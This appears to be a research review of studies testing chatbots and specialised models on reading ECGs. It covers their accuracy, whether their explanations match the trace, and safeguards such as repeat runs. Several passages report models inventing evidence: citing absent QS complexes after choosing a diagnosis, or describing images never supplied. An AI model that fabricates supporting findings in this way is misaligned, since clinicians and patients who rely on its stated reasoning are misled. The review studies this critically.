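The ranking of the models is uncertain. With 70 ECGs, the study could not reliably detect differences in overall accuracy smaller than 22 percentage points. The researchers did not try the short prompt on the chatbots, so PULSE's best results cannot be compared directly with theirs. The researchers also had to convert PULSE's free-text reports into yes-or-no answers themselves, and they counted any finding that a report did not mention as a "no".

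### Atrial fibrillation in 37,000 recordings

The Göttingen result for AF is based on nine patients. *Trusting AI with Your Heart* (Cenikj, Steger and colleagues, 2025), a Munich study, tested older models on 37,090 ECGs, 1,780 of them with AF. The recordings came from a public collection, from which the researchers removed those with atrial flutter, a related rhythm. They gave plots of the ECGs and the same prompt to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 and several versions of Meta's LLaMA, and compared the answers with those of a dedicated detector.

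GPT-4o found 41.5% of the AF cases. Both Gemini models found fewer than half, while the dedicated detector found 78.9%.

Gemini 1.5 Flash nevertheless had the highest accuracy, at 94.2% compared with 93.9% for the detector. A program that always answered "no AF" would have been 95.2% accurate. The detector found about 1,400 of the 1,780 AF cases. Gemini's specificity was 98.7%, and if its accuracy and specificity both cover the whole collection, it found only roughly 90 cases, or about 5%.

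GPT-4o also raised false alarms. When a detector answers only yes or no, its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, which is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. The dedicated detector's figures match this exactly. If the same is true of GPT-4o, its AUROC of 59.1% implies a specificity of about 77%. It would then have raised about 8,200 false alarms while finding about 740 cases, a PPV of 8%.

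The researchers tested only the LLaMA models and the detector on a second dataset of 6,254 ECGs from a population study in southern Germany. The best LLaMA version found 34% of the 136 AF cases, while the detector found 87.5%.

Cenikj and colleagues blame the images, which they think remove the irregular timing that identifies atrial fibrillation (AF). That can't be the whole explanation, because cardiologists diagnose AF from printed ECGs every day.

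### Is this ECG normal or abnormal?

A patient who uploads an ECG usually wants to know whether it is normal, which is a simpler question than the nine from Göttingen. Ahammad, Abbott and Dorraki (2026), in *Physiology-Aware CNN and Zero-Shot Multimodal LLMs for ECG Image Classification*, tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on this question with 1,488 ECGs from a Chinese hospital, about half of them normal. Each model had to label every image normal or abnormal and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated the test three times, with and without the grid that shows the scale.

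The models' AUROC was between 51% and 53%, barely better than guessing. With the grid, GPT-5.2 flagged 83% of the abnormal ECGs, but its PPV was 50%, which means it also flagged about 83% of the normal ones. Gemini flagged 38% of the abnormal ECGs and about 35% of the normal ones.

Neural networks trained for the task reached an AUROC of 92% to 94% on images from the same set, so the images contained information that the language models failed to use. The networks had the advantage of being trained on 11,896 ECGs from the same hospital, labelled in the same way. On German ECGs, which were not in their training data, their AUROC was about 85%, still far above the language models' scores on the Chinese ECGs.

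Engelstein, Ramon-Gonen and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of the GPT-4o Model in Interpreting Electrocardiogram Images for Cardiac Diagnostics*, obtained much better results by changing the prompt. They took ECGs from an Israeli hospital, 30 of them normal and 30 abnormal. The abnormal ones showed AF, a heart attack with a raised ST segment, a left or right bundle branch block, or a pacemaker rhythm. The researchers tried six prompts:

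| What GPT-4o received with the ECG | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 100% | 7% |
| The task and brief descriptions | 100% | 13% |
| Detailed guidance on what to look for | 93% | 33% |
| Six labelled examples | 67% | 78% |
| Six examples and guidance | 67% | 93% |
| Ten examples and guidance | 70% | 97% |

Without examples in its prompt, GPT-4o called nearly every ECG abnormal, much as GPT-5.2 did in the larger study. Adding examples raised balanced accuracy from about 53% to 83%, so the model became better at distinguishing normal from abnormal ECGs, not just more reluctant to call them abnormal. It no longer raised false alarms on almost every normal ECG, but it missed three in ten abnormal ones.

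The 83% figure is probably too high. Engelstein and colleagues included only high-quality ECGs with a single diagnosis, and the best of six prompts tends to look better than it is when all six are tested on nearly the same images. Their narrow confidence interval for accuracy, 82% to 85%, reflects five repeat runs on the same 50 ECGs. Sampling 50 different patients could easily move the figure by ten percentage points either way.

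GPT-4o was also poor at naming the condition. Given six options, it chose correctly 28% of the time without examples and 41% with examples and guidance, compared with 17% expected from random guessing.

The wording of the question may affect which error a model makes. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 usually answered "abnormal" when asked to choose between normal and abnormal, whereas the Göttingen models usually answered "no" when asked about a specific finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4's answers on conduction block do not fit this pattern, so it is only a tendency. Even so, a patient could get a false alarm from one question and false reassurance from another about the same ECG.

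### Why some studies report much better results

In *Pilot Study Comparing Emergency Physician and Artificial Intelligence-supported Interpretations of Electrocardiograms* (Gün, 2026), ChatGPT-4 fully agreed with an experienced emergency physician on 18 of 20 ECGs, meaning that they agreed on the rhythm, axis, ST segment and T wave, diagnosis and recommended treatment. The chatbot matched the physician on all six heart attacks and all six common arrhythmias, including AF. In Göttingen, a chatbot also called ChatGPT-4 found only one of 14 ST shifts and no AF.

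A likely reason is that Gün took the ECGs from two public teaching websites, ECGpedia and The ECG Library, which publish them with explanations. Both sites could be in ChatGPT's training data, so the chatbot might have recalled an answer instead of reading the trace. Nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this. The Göttingen ECGs came from a hospital's own records a few weeks before the test, so memorization could hardly have helped there.

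Teaching sites also choose clear examples, which would make the test easier even for a model that had not been trained on the images. To separate the effect of clarity from the effect of training on the images, researchers would need new ECGs that are as clear as the published ones.

Gün's set contained no normal ECGs, so the study can't measure false alarms. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for the 90% agreement runs from 69% to 98%. A single physician supplied the reference answers. One of the two disagreements was serious because ChatGPT-4 did not recommend intravenous magnesium, the standard first treatment, for an ECG showing torsades de pointes. Gün's account is inconsistent about whether the chatbot recognised the rhythm.

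Multiple-choice questions make the task easier in another way, because the correct diagnosis is among the options. Burger, writing for the medical website JournalFeed, describes a Turkish study in which 30 emergency practitioners and three AI models, including GPT-4o, answered 50 such questions from an ECG textbook. The practitioners scored only slightly higher. A model can eliminate options that don't fit, or recognise a textbook case from a few features. An ECG uploaded by a patient has no list of options and may show several findings at once.

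Some good results may reflect medical knowledge more than the ability to read a trace. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* (Gendler, Nadkarni and colleagues, 2026), a review of research published up to April 2024, cites a study in which ChatGPT-4 was right on 36 of 40 ECG vignettes (short case descriptions) and emergency physicians were right on 31. If a description already mentions an irregular rhythm without P waves, the model doesn't have to find those features in a trace.

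Models did worse in tests on ordinary patients. In *Evaluation of AI-based ECG analysis accuracy using Chat GPT-4 and Gemini* (2025), researchers uploaded the ECGs of 130 patients referred to heart rhythm specialists, and both models had low accuracy compared with three specialists. The Göttingen researchers also rated the difficulty of their ECGs, and every model did worse on harder ones. ChatGPT-5's accuracy on the 18 hardest was 61%.

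A model can achieve high sensitivity simply by calling most recordings abnormal. In *On the Potential of Large Language Models in ECG-based AFib*, Slim, Abbas and colleagues tested LLaMA 3.2 on images of AF and sinus rhythm. Given two leads and told to reason step by step, the model identified 97% of the AF cases but only 34% of the sinus rhythms. The researchers also used different prompts for the two groups, which may have hinted at the answer. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on a patient whose rhythm was unknown.

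No experiment has isolated any one of these explanations, since the studies differ in several ways at once. But ChatGPT-4 produced some of the best and some of the worst results, so the choice of ECGs and questions must account for much of the spread.

### Finding where a premature beat begins

ChatGPT 5.4 did moderately well on the narrower task of locating the source of abnormal heartbeats. Matsumoto, Fujisaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model‐Based Localization of Premature Ventricular Contraction Origins*, studied 157 Japanese patients with premature ventricular beats or ventricular tachycardia (VT). Doctors had already located the source during a procedure to destroy the tissue responsible. It was on the right side of the heart in 103 patients and on the left in 54. The side matters for planning because the procedure has a higher risk of complications on the left.

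With a single prompt, ChatGPT 5.4 chose the correct side 64.7% of the time, slightly less than the 65.6% it would have scored by always answering "right". It identified only 18% of the left-sided cases. In one error that the researchers examined, it seemed to have described a normal beat instead of the premature one.

The researchers then divided the task into stages. The model first located the premature beat, then assessed its direction in one chest lead, its axis, and how its shape changed across the chest leads. An ordinary program converted these assessments into points and added them up. Accuracy rose to 71.9%, and the AUROC was 72%, close to the 71% for a neural network the researchers had trained for comparison.

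That network was a weak baseline, since other groups have reported about 90% accuracy on similar tasks with networks trained on more data. The two methods also differed in their prompts and in how they reached the final answer, so the stages may not account for all of the gain. The result still suggests that a chatbot may be more capable than its failure with one broad prompt indicates. It does not show that the model can detect whether premature beats are present, because every patient in the study had the arrhythmia and the prompt included an instruction to find it.

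### What is known about newer models

The most recent broad test is *CardioBench*, published in July 2026. It tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3, which came out between February and May of that year. When asked to interpret, in their own words, ECG images from a Shanghai hospital, the models scored an average of 17 out of 100, and the best scored 20. They averaged 86 when asked to compile written test results into a report.

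These scores combine the share of expected findings that the answer included with a general rating of its quality, so a score of 20 does not mean that the model read one ECG in five correctly. There is also some doubt about the benchmark, because six of the seven models did worse than random guessing on its multiple-choice ethics questions, and the researchers call for a check of that answer key. They do not raise this concern about the ECG task, where all seven models did badly.

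One published example suggests that the Göttingen errors persist. *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL on an ECG with AF and a right bundle branch block, and all three reported sinus rhythm. This is a single case from a paper that presents a competing system, and researchers have an incentive to choose examples that their rivals get wrong.

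Newer models have not been consistently better at this task. ChatGPT-5 outscored ChatGPT-4 in Göttingen, but GPT-5.2 was no better than GPT-4.1 at separating normal from abnormal ECGs in the study by Ahammad and colleagues.

The evidence covers OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.4, Google's up to Gemini 3.5 Flash and, apart from the single example, Anthropic's only up to Claude Opus 4.1. It doesn't show how GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 would perform. General-purpose models have improved quickly at other tasks, and a large gain on ECGs is possible. Most of these tests required the model to read an image unaided. A current model that can run measuring software on the digital recording might do much better, but such a test would measure the whole system, including the software.

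### Brain waves, pulse waveforms and vital signs

All the accuracy figures above come from ECGs. Researchers are also applying language models to electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity, to light-sensor waveforms from pulse oximeters and watches, and to vital signs. Han and colleagues review this work, including Thought2Text for EEGs and SensorLM for wearable sensors.

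Much of this research has aims other than finding abnormalities, such as translating brain signals into text, generating artificial signals and assessing a wearer's general health. Han and colleagues also want researchers to check more than predictive accuracy, including whether an answer is based on something in the signal and stays consistent over time.

The ECG results can't replace tests on these signals. A pulse waveform can show that the heartbeat is irregular, for example, but it has no P waves to help distinguish AF from frequent premature beats. False alarms would also have different causes, such as a loose sensor or cold fingers. A model that reads ECGs well could therefore be unreliable on pulse oximeter recordings.

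## Do the models' explanations describe the trace they were given?

The explanations often do not describe the trace the models were given. In the two main tests of ECG explanations, the models could usually name the features a doctor should look for, but they frequently reported features that were absent or failed to locate features on the trace. Researchers call a stated finding "grounded" if it corresponds to something measurable in the signal.

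### How a good explanation can mislead

Suppose a chatbot reports a left bundle branch block because the QRS complex lasts 150 ms and is notched in the leads that face the left side of the heart. A clinician who knows the diagnostic criteria will find these reasons convincing, but they support the diagnosis only if this patient's QRS complex is that wide and notched.

A clinician can check an explanation against medical knowledge in seconds, but checking it against the trace takes almost as long as reading the ECG from scratch. A clinician who makes only the quick check will catch bad logic but miss findings that the model invented. A label without an explanation would at least give the clinician no reason to skip the trace.

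*Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) includes an example answer from GPT-4o. The answer goes through the rhythm, PR interval, QRS width and ST segment in order, then gives an incorrect diagnosis of AF, citing an irregular rhythm without clear P waves.

Models can produce such descriptions without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about images but supplied none. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose a missing ECG. Its answers leaned towards disease, and a heart attack with a raised ST segment was among the common diagnoses. A failed upload could therefore cause a false alarm with a detailed explanation.

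### One left bundle branch block, step by step

*ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could support a diagnosis with evidence from the trace. It used 6,443 cases covering 17 diagnoses, drawn from two public collections, PTB-XL from Germany and MIMIC-IV-ECG from a Boston hospital. For most diagnoses, each collection supplied about 100 ECGs with the condition and 100 without.

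Every case starts with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the ECG suggests a complete left bundle branch block. Whatever the answer, the model then has to work through the evidence in four steps:

1. **Criterion.** The model chooses what to check first from a list. For this block, the right choice is the width of the QRS complex.
2. **Finding.** It answers whether the QRS complex is too wide on this ECG.
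3. **Grounding.** It picks the part of the trace that shows a wide QRS complex, then the range that contains the measured width, from 120–130 ms up to more than 160 ms. Some findings also require it to pick the right leads.
4. **Decision.** It answers whether the findings so far establish the diagnosis. The correct answer here is that further findings are required, since other conditions also widen the QRS complex.

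The model repeats these steps for three more findings: a QRS complex that points mainly downwards in the two chest leads nearest the breastbone, a QRS complex with a single upward wave in the leads facing the left side of the heart, and a notch in that wave. The correct decision is "yes" only after the fourth finding.

Oh and colleagues show how they would score a hypothetical model on this case. For the first finding, the model picks the right criterion, recognises the wide QRS complex and locates it, but picks the wrong width. It earns one point for each of the first two steps and half a point for the third, or 2.5 out of 4. The researchers then give it the correct answers for that finding and move on to the next. The model gets all four points for the second finding, one for the third because it says the feature is absent, and two for the fourth because it picks the wrong leads. Its average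 across the four findings is 2.375.

They report four main measures:

- **Initial accuracy** is the share of opening yes-or-no questions that the model answers correctly.
- **Completion** is the share of cases in which it gets every later step right. The hypothetical model fails because of one wrong width. A lenient version forgives a wrong decision when the correct answer was that further findings are required.
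- **Depth** is the average number of points per finding, from 0 to 4.
- **Accuracy with findings supplied** is the share of correct final decisions when the prompt already contains the correct answers to all the earlier steps.

### High accuracy, few complete chains

The models included ECG-R1, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ECG-R1*, trained to explain ECGs in a fixed series of steps. These are some of the results on the German collection:

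| Model | Initial accuracy | Completion | Lenient completion | Depth | Accuracy with findings supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% | 8.3% | 1.99 | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% | 11.3% | 2.08 | 92.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.7% | 3.1% | 4.9% | 1.99 | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 59.4% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 1.62 | 89.5% |
| PULSE | 81.4% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 1.24 | 34.5% |
| GEM | 84.4% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 1.34 | 67.3% |
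| ECG-R1 | 85.9% | 6.4% | 6.7% | 1.79 | 22.6% |
| Random answers | 49.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.32 | 33.7% |

No model completed more than 7% of cases in either collection. The general-purpose models were also weak on the opening question. The condition in question was absent in 1,707 of the 3,084 German cases, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 55.4%, almost the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The general-purpose models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

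A depth of about 2 means a typical model chose the right criterion but then failed to find the feature or locate it on the trace. To see how much the models relied on the trace, Oh and colleagues repeated the test on three of them without the ECG. Initial accuracy on the German cases fell to between 50% and 55%, so the models had used the ECG for their first answer. Depth fell much less, from 2.08 to 1.88 for Gemini 3 Flash and from 1.79 to 1.51 for ECG-R1. The researchers conclude that the models get an overall impression from the ECG but make little use of its details.

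Depth is a weak test of whether an explanation describes the trace, because a model that applied the criteria correctly but guessed whether each finding was present would score about 1.5 without using the ECG. The completion results are more mixed. ECG-R1's completion fell from 6.4% with the ECG to 0.4% without it, so its few complete chains did depend on having one. But Gemini 3 Flash still completed 5.4% of cases when given an ECG from an unrelated case with a different diagnosis, compared with 6.8% when given the right one.

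### Supplying the correct findings

When the researchers supplied the correct findings, seven of the nine general-purpose models chose the right diagnosis in 86% to 92% of the German cases. GPT-5.2 scored 83% on the Boston cases. These models can evidently infer a diagnosis from findings. They do not need the trace to do so, because the prompt describes everything relevant. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93% on this measure without an ECG.

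ECG-R1 scored 22.6%, worse than random answers. It kept answering that further findings were required, even when the prompt contained all of them. When the researchers allowed only "yes" or "no" in a separate experiment, its accuracy with the full evidence rose to about 90%. They suspect that training on a narrow range of instructions left it unable to handle the unfamiliar option, but they have not tested the effect of the wording on its own. The low score is therefore poor evidence that ECG-R1 can't reason from findings. Answering that more findings are needed probably lowers its completion rate too, since a complete chain has to end with the right decision.

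### Is the test too strict?

An average case takes about 11 questions, and one mistake ends the chain. If a model answered each question correctly 78% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 6% of cases. A model that reads traces fairly well could therefore look very poor if judged by completion alone.

Oh and colleagues addressed this by giving the test to two physicians, a general practitioner and a specialist in internal medicine. They chose one case for each line of reasoning in the test, 73 from the German collection and 74 from Boston. The results for the German cases were:

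| Share correct | Gemini 3 Flash | ECG-R1 | General practitioner | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening question | 67% | 85% | 86% | 86% |
| Choosing the criterion | 96% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Identifying the finding | 61% | 73% | 90% | 93% |
| Picking the leads | 68% | 54% | 98% | 100% |
| Locating it on the trace | 53% | 26% | 100% | 99% |
| Picking the measured range | 36% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
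| Decision | 67% | 36% | 87% | 92% |
| Completion | 7% | 8% | 56% | 71% |

ECG-R1 almost matched the physicians on the opening question but was far behind on every question that required a specific part of the trace. It scored 30% when choosing among five measurement ranges, not much above the 20% expected from guessing. The test is strict even for physicians, so a model's 7% is better compared with their 56% or 71% than with 100%. The gap is still very large, although there were only two physicians and neither was a cardiologist.

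Completion rates fell slightly when three of the models had to state times and measurements in their own words, so the multiple-choice format does not seem to be what limits their performance.

The answer key is another possible problem because software produces it. A neural network marks the waves, and a program measures them and applies diagnostic rules. In a separate check against expert markings, the software found every QRS complex, but a boundary counted as correct if it was within 150 ms of the expert's. This tolerance is longer than a normal QRS complex, so the check doesn't show that the software can distinguish a QRS width of 125 ms from one of 135 ms.

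Errors in the answer key are unlikely to explain the gap. The physicians had no access to the software's output, yet the specialist chose the same measurement range as the software at least 97% of the time in both collections. Oh and colleagues also kept only cases in which the software agreed with the collection's own diagnosis, and they reviewed the cases by hand with help from three specialists. But this selection removed noisy recordings and borderline values, such as a PR interval of 205 ms, so the models would probably do worse on ordinary patients.

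The requirement that every model follow the same steps is harder to defend. An experienced doctor may diagnose a block from one decisive feature and skip the rest, as Oh and colleagues acknowledge, but a model that did the same would fail to complete the case. That is a good reason not to treat completion as a measure of diagnostic skill, though a model that reports a wide QRS complex and then can't locate one in the trace has still made an error.

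### Checking an explanation with code

In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) let each model explain its answer in its own way. Their method, ECG_ReasonEval, separately scores perception (whether the stated findings are in the signal) and deduction (whether those findings point to the right diagnosis).

To check perception, Claude Opus 4.5 splits the explanation into findings and writes code that tests each one on the digital recording. For example, if the explanation mentions irregular heartbeats, the code measures the times between beats. A separate neural network marks the waves first.

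To check deduction, a program removes the diagnosis from the explanation and searches a database compiled from four medical reference sites for the criteria most similar to the remaining text. The explanation scores well if those criteria belong to the patient's true diagnosis.

The researchers tested the perception check on a random sample of 1,000 cardiologists' notes and their ECGs, holding back a tenth for tuning. The code confirmed 83% of the findings, and every finding in 67% of the notes. When the researchers reversed the descriptions, for instance by changing a raised ST segment to a lowered one, 12% of the notes still passed in full. Physicians reviewed the failures in the tuning set and attributed 63% of them to the wave-marking network. In another 17%, they all agreed that the code was right and the cardiologist's note was wrong.

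For deduction, three physicians wrote their own criteria for each diagnosis. The closest match to these criteria in the database had the right diagnosis 79% to 83% of the time.

The models answered four sets of questions, and the table gives each model's range across the four:

| Source of the explanation | Findings confirmed | Explanations with every finding confirmed | Closest criteria match the true diagnosis | Final answer correct |
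|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plots | 63–67% | 15–16% | 28–47% | 28–39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, plots | 52–59% | 3–6% | 18–25% | 20–22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, numbers | 53–66% | 2–9% | 5–22% | 14–18% |
| OpenTSLM | 52–62% | 7–30% | 4–20% | 1–15% |
| QoQ-Med | 46–69% | 0–25% | 9–21% | 8–14% |
| Physicians | 83% | 67% | 79–83% | not tested |

OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med, smaller models trained to take in signals directly, had the best perception scores on some tasks but the weakest deduction. In one example, OpenTSLM correctly reported inverted T waves but failed to connect them with a thickened heart muscle. Claude had the opposite problem. It correctly diagnosed a heart attack but cited "deep QS complexes", which suggest one but were not on the ECG. Xu and colleagues think Claude chose the diagnosis first and then invented evidence to fit.

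They conclude that leading general-purpose models reason better than they perceive. This describes Claude better than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had both the most consistent perception scores and the best deduction. Both models scored far below the physicians on deduction, so their reasoning was strong only compared with the smaller models.

Gemini's explanations passed in full only slightly more often than the falsified notes did. This comparison is rough because an explanation that lists more findings has more chances to fail. The share of individual findings confirmed is a fairer measure for long explanations, and on it Gemini scored about 16 to 20 percentage points below the cardiologists. But a model could score reasonably well on this measure by listing normal features that most ECGs have.

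The deduction score has a flaw too. If a model mistakes a normal rhythm for an irregular one and concludes that the patient has AF, its logic is sound, but it gets no credit because the criteria it retrieves are for the wrong diagnosis. This probably explains part of the strong correlation (0.70) that Xu and colleagues report between deduction and final accuracy. The correlation between perception and final accuracy was only 0.18, which suggests that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its descriptions are true. Both correlations are uncertain because they are based on five model set-ups and four tasks.

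Cardiologists who rated explanations directly were more favourable. In Jin and colleagues' study, four cardiologists gave ECG-R1 an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy on 100 cases, compared with 2.83 for GPT-5.1. In *OpenTSLM* (2025), five cardiologists judged 92.9% of that model's interpretations correct or partly correct, but rated its recognition of ECG patterns positively only 65.5% of the time. A cardiologist can give a good overall rating despite a wrong measurement that would end a chain in the benchmark. ECG-R1 was also explaining ECGs in the format it had learned, while Oh and colleagues gave it unfamiliar questions.

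### Why a model might learn to explain without looking

Oh and colleagues partly blame how researchers produce explanations for training. To train PULSE, Liu and colleagues gave a language model written ECG reports, without the ECGs themselves, and had it compose questions and answers. A second language model scored these for qualities such as clarity and relevance, and people reviewed those with low scores.

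Suppose a report says only "left bundle branch block". A language model that has to explain the diagnosis can add a wide, notched QRS complex, because those features usually accompany the block. It has no way of knowing whether this patient's QRS complex is notched. PULSE then learns from the invented explanation by minimising:

Loss = −Σ log P(next word of the written answer | ECG, question, earlier words)

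The loss falls as PULSE gives each word of the written answer a higher probability. Once PULSE has recognised the block from the ECG's overall appearance, it can predict the word "notched" from the diagnosis alone, so looking for a notch would not reduce the loss. If this patient's QRS complex is smooth, the training pushes PULSE away from the correct description.

Lan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GEM*, found a training answer for PULSE that reversed the criterion for a leftward axis. The answer cited a QRS complex that is mostly negative in lead I and positive in lead II, but the criterion is positive in lead I and negative in lead II. A model trained on this answer learns to give a wrong reason for its diagnosis.

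Lan and colleagues tried to avoid such errors when training GEM by having software measure every heartbeat and GPT-4o write the explanations from those measurements. Jin and colleagues did much the same for ECG-R1, using a different language model and adding a procedure from an ECG textbook. Both language models therefore had real measurements, but not the trace itself. Cardiologists disagreed with some of GPT-4o's explanations, including one that reported no sign of reduced blood flow where a cardiologist suspected it.

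A later stage of ECG-R1's training also rewarded the model for including key phrases from the written explanation, without checking them against the ECG. The usual way of grading these models has the same weakness. GPT-4o, which wrote GEM's training explanations, also scored GEM's answers against written criteria without seeing the trace.

Explanations based on measurements may have helped a little, since GEM and ECG-R1 completed slightly more cases than PULSE, but they can't be the whole solution. Invented explanations can't be the whole cause either, because the general-purpose models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the same difficulty.

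*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) argues more broadly that ordinary training never shows a model how to respond when the image is missing or wrong, so the model answers from the question instead. Extra training cut the rate of such answers in ten base models from 45–88% to 3–18%, but the models then refused some valid images. Most of the remaining errors involved wrong images from the right field, which for an ECG would mean something like another patient's trace.

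At least one ECG-specialised model does better when the signal is missing. In *ECG-LLM* (2026), the model responded to a missing trace with a request for one instead of a diagnosis, and its answers stopped making clinical sense when the input was random noise. These checks were informal, and a model that passes them could still describe a real trace wrongly.

Researchers could test the effect of invented explanations directly by training two copies of one model on the same ECGs, one with explanations cardiologists wrote from the traces and the other with explanations a language model wrote from the reports. None of these studies made that comparison.

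## Can repeat runs, confidence scores or a supervising clinician catch the errors?

All three safeguards catch some errors, but none is reliable. Repeating a question can reveal an answer that changes between runs, but not an error that recurs every time. Models' stated confidence is almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones. Doctors overrule many wrong computer readings but are misled by others.

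### Asking the same question five times

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same ECG can get a different answer on a second attempt. To measure how often this happens, Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, gave 13 ECGs to five models in March 2026. They submitted each ECG five times through the models' ordinary web pages, each time in a new chat. The prompt asked for the heart rate and included six multiple-choice questions, such as whether the rhythm was regular and whether the QRS complex was narrow or wide.

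The researchers measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa (κ), which compares the agreement between runs with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of runs that agree, averaged over the ECGs. If four runs return "regular" and one returns "irregular", 6 of the 10 pairs agree, so P for that ECG is 60%. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the model gave each answer as often as it did overall, but its answers did not depend on the ECG. A κ of 1 means the runs always agree, and a κ of 0 means they agree only as often as expected by chance.

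| Model | Accuracy on the six questions | Average heart rate error (beats a minute) | Average κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 5.0 (Baidu) | 64.9% | 31.7 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.6% | 17.5 | 0.51 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 64.4% | 14.8 | 0.61 |
| Grok 4.1 | 58.2% | 46.7 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.3% | 19.2 | 0.73 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent model but the least accurate, while ERNIE 5.0 was the least consistent and narrowly the most accurate. Stelling and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result. Over 13 runs on 40 ECGs, DeepSeek's answers were more consistent than GPT-4o's (κ of 0.71 against 0.47), but DeepSeek was typically right on 22 ECGs and GPT-4o on 27.

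None of the five models reached 75.6%, the score for always giving the most common answer to each question. Their heart rate estimates were also poor. Even ChatGPT-5.3's average error of 15 beats a minute could make a normal rate of 90 look like an abnormally fast 105.

With only 13 ECGs, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points, so the ranking by accuracy could easily be due to chance. There is also some doubt about the reference answers, because they came from existing clinical readings that the researchers, who work in fields such as plastic surgery and nuclear medicine, reviewed among themselves.

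κ can be low even when a model's answers barely vary. Suppose a model answers "regular" in 62 of its 65 readings, and the three "irregular" answers fall on three different ECGs. Two runs then agree 91% of the time, slightly less than expected by chance, so κ is just below zero. This may be why ChatGPT-5.3 had a κ of only 0.13 for rhythm, even though it was right 83% of the time.

It can't account for all of ERNIE's inconsistency. For the ST segment and T wave, always answering "normal" would have been right 62% of the time, and any other fixed answer at most 15%. ERNIE was right 37% of the time with a κ of 0.06, so its answers must have varied considerably between runs.

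### Why a model can be wrong every time

Claude Opus 4.6 was right about the ST segment and T wave only 20% of the time, but the agreement between its repeat runs was κ = 0.65, so it often repeated the same wrong answer.

Repeat runs can't correct such errors because the network that processes the image normally produces the same output each time, and randomness usually enters after this step. Any detail the network loses is therefore missing from all five runs. Stelling and colleagues suspect that it loses small shifts in the ST segment and is more likely to preserve the width of the QRS complex.

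The random part comes when the model picks its words. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how random this choice is. If a model's internal score for "normal" is two points higher than its score for "abnormal", and these are the only options, the probability of "normal" is:

P(normal) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2/T))

This gives 88% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.5. If the ECG is abnormal, lowering the temperature makes the model more consistent and more often wrong. People who use a chatbot's web page generally can't see or change this setting, so they can't tell whether a steady answer reflects strong evidence or a low temperature.

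Taking the majority answer from several runs has the same limitation. It removes occasional errors but reinforces those the model usually makes. If five independent runs each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right 84% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

Disagreement between runs is still a useful warning. In a multiple-choice test of GPT-4V on 62 ECGs, also cited by Stelling and colleagues, the model answered 53% of the questions correctly on all three attempts and 84% correctly on at least one. Comparing the attempts would therefore have flagged the 31% it got right only once or twice. It got the other 16% wrong all three times, and the comparison would have flagged those errors only if the wrong answers differed.

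### Thirty-six suspected heart attacks

*ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Akar, Kokulu and Sert, 2026) tested both repeat runs and stated confidence in detecting occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a heart attack caused by a blocked coronary artery that doctors need to reopen quickly. Doctors usually look for a raised ST segment, but the standard thresholds for that sign identify only about 43% of blockages.

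The researchers used 36 ECGs from patients sent for emergency angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries with injected dye. The angiography had shown an acute blockage or reduced flow in 24 patients and no blockage responsible for their condition in the other 12. In February 2026, ChatGPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, five emergency medicine specialists and five doctors training in that specialty read all 36 ECGs. The researchers told them only that each patient had a moderate risk of a heart attack or a related condition, and asked for a yes or no answer.

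The researchers put each ECG to the two language models five times in separate chats. They also submitted it once to Queen of Hearts, a neural network that the company Powerful Medical sells for detecting blocked arteries from ECG images. Queen of Hearts always gives the same output for the same image. For the language models and each group of doctors, the majority answer counted:

| Reader | Blockages missed (of 24) | False alarms (of 12) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
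|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen of Hearts | 1 | 4 | 86% | 81% |
| Specialists | 8 | 1 | 75% | 79% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 11 | 1 | 67% | 73% |
| Residents | 9 | 6 | 58% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10 | 6 | 56% | 54% |

After majority voting over five runs, ChatGPT still had 11 misses and Gemini had 10. ChatGPT's κ was 0.49, which means that two of its runs disagreed about a quarter of the time. Gemini's was 0.24, and its runs disagreed more than a third of the time. The specialists' κ was 0.40 and the residents' was 0.09, but the doctors' figures measure agreement between different people.

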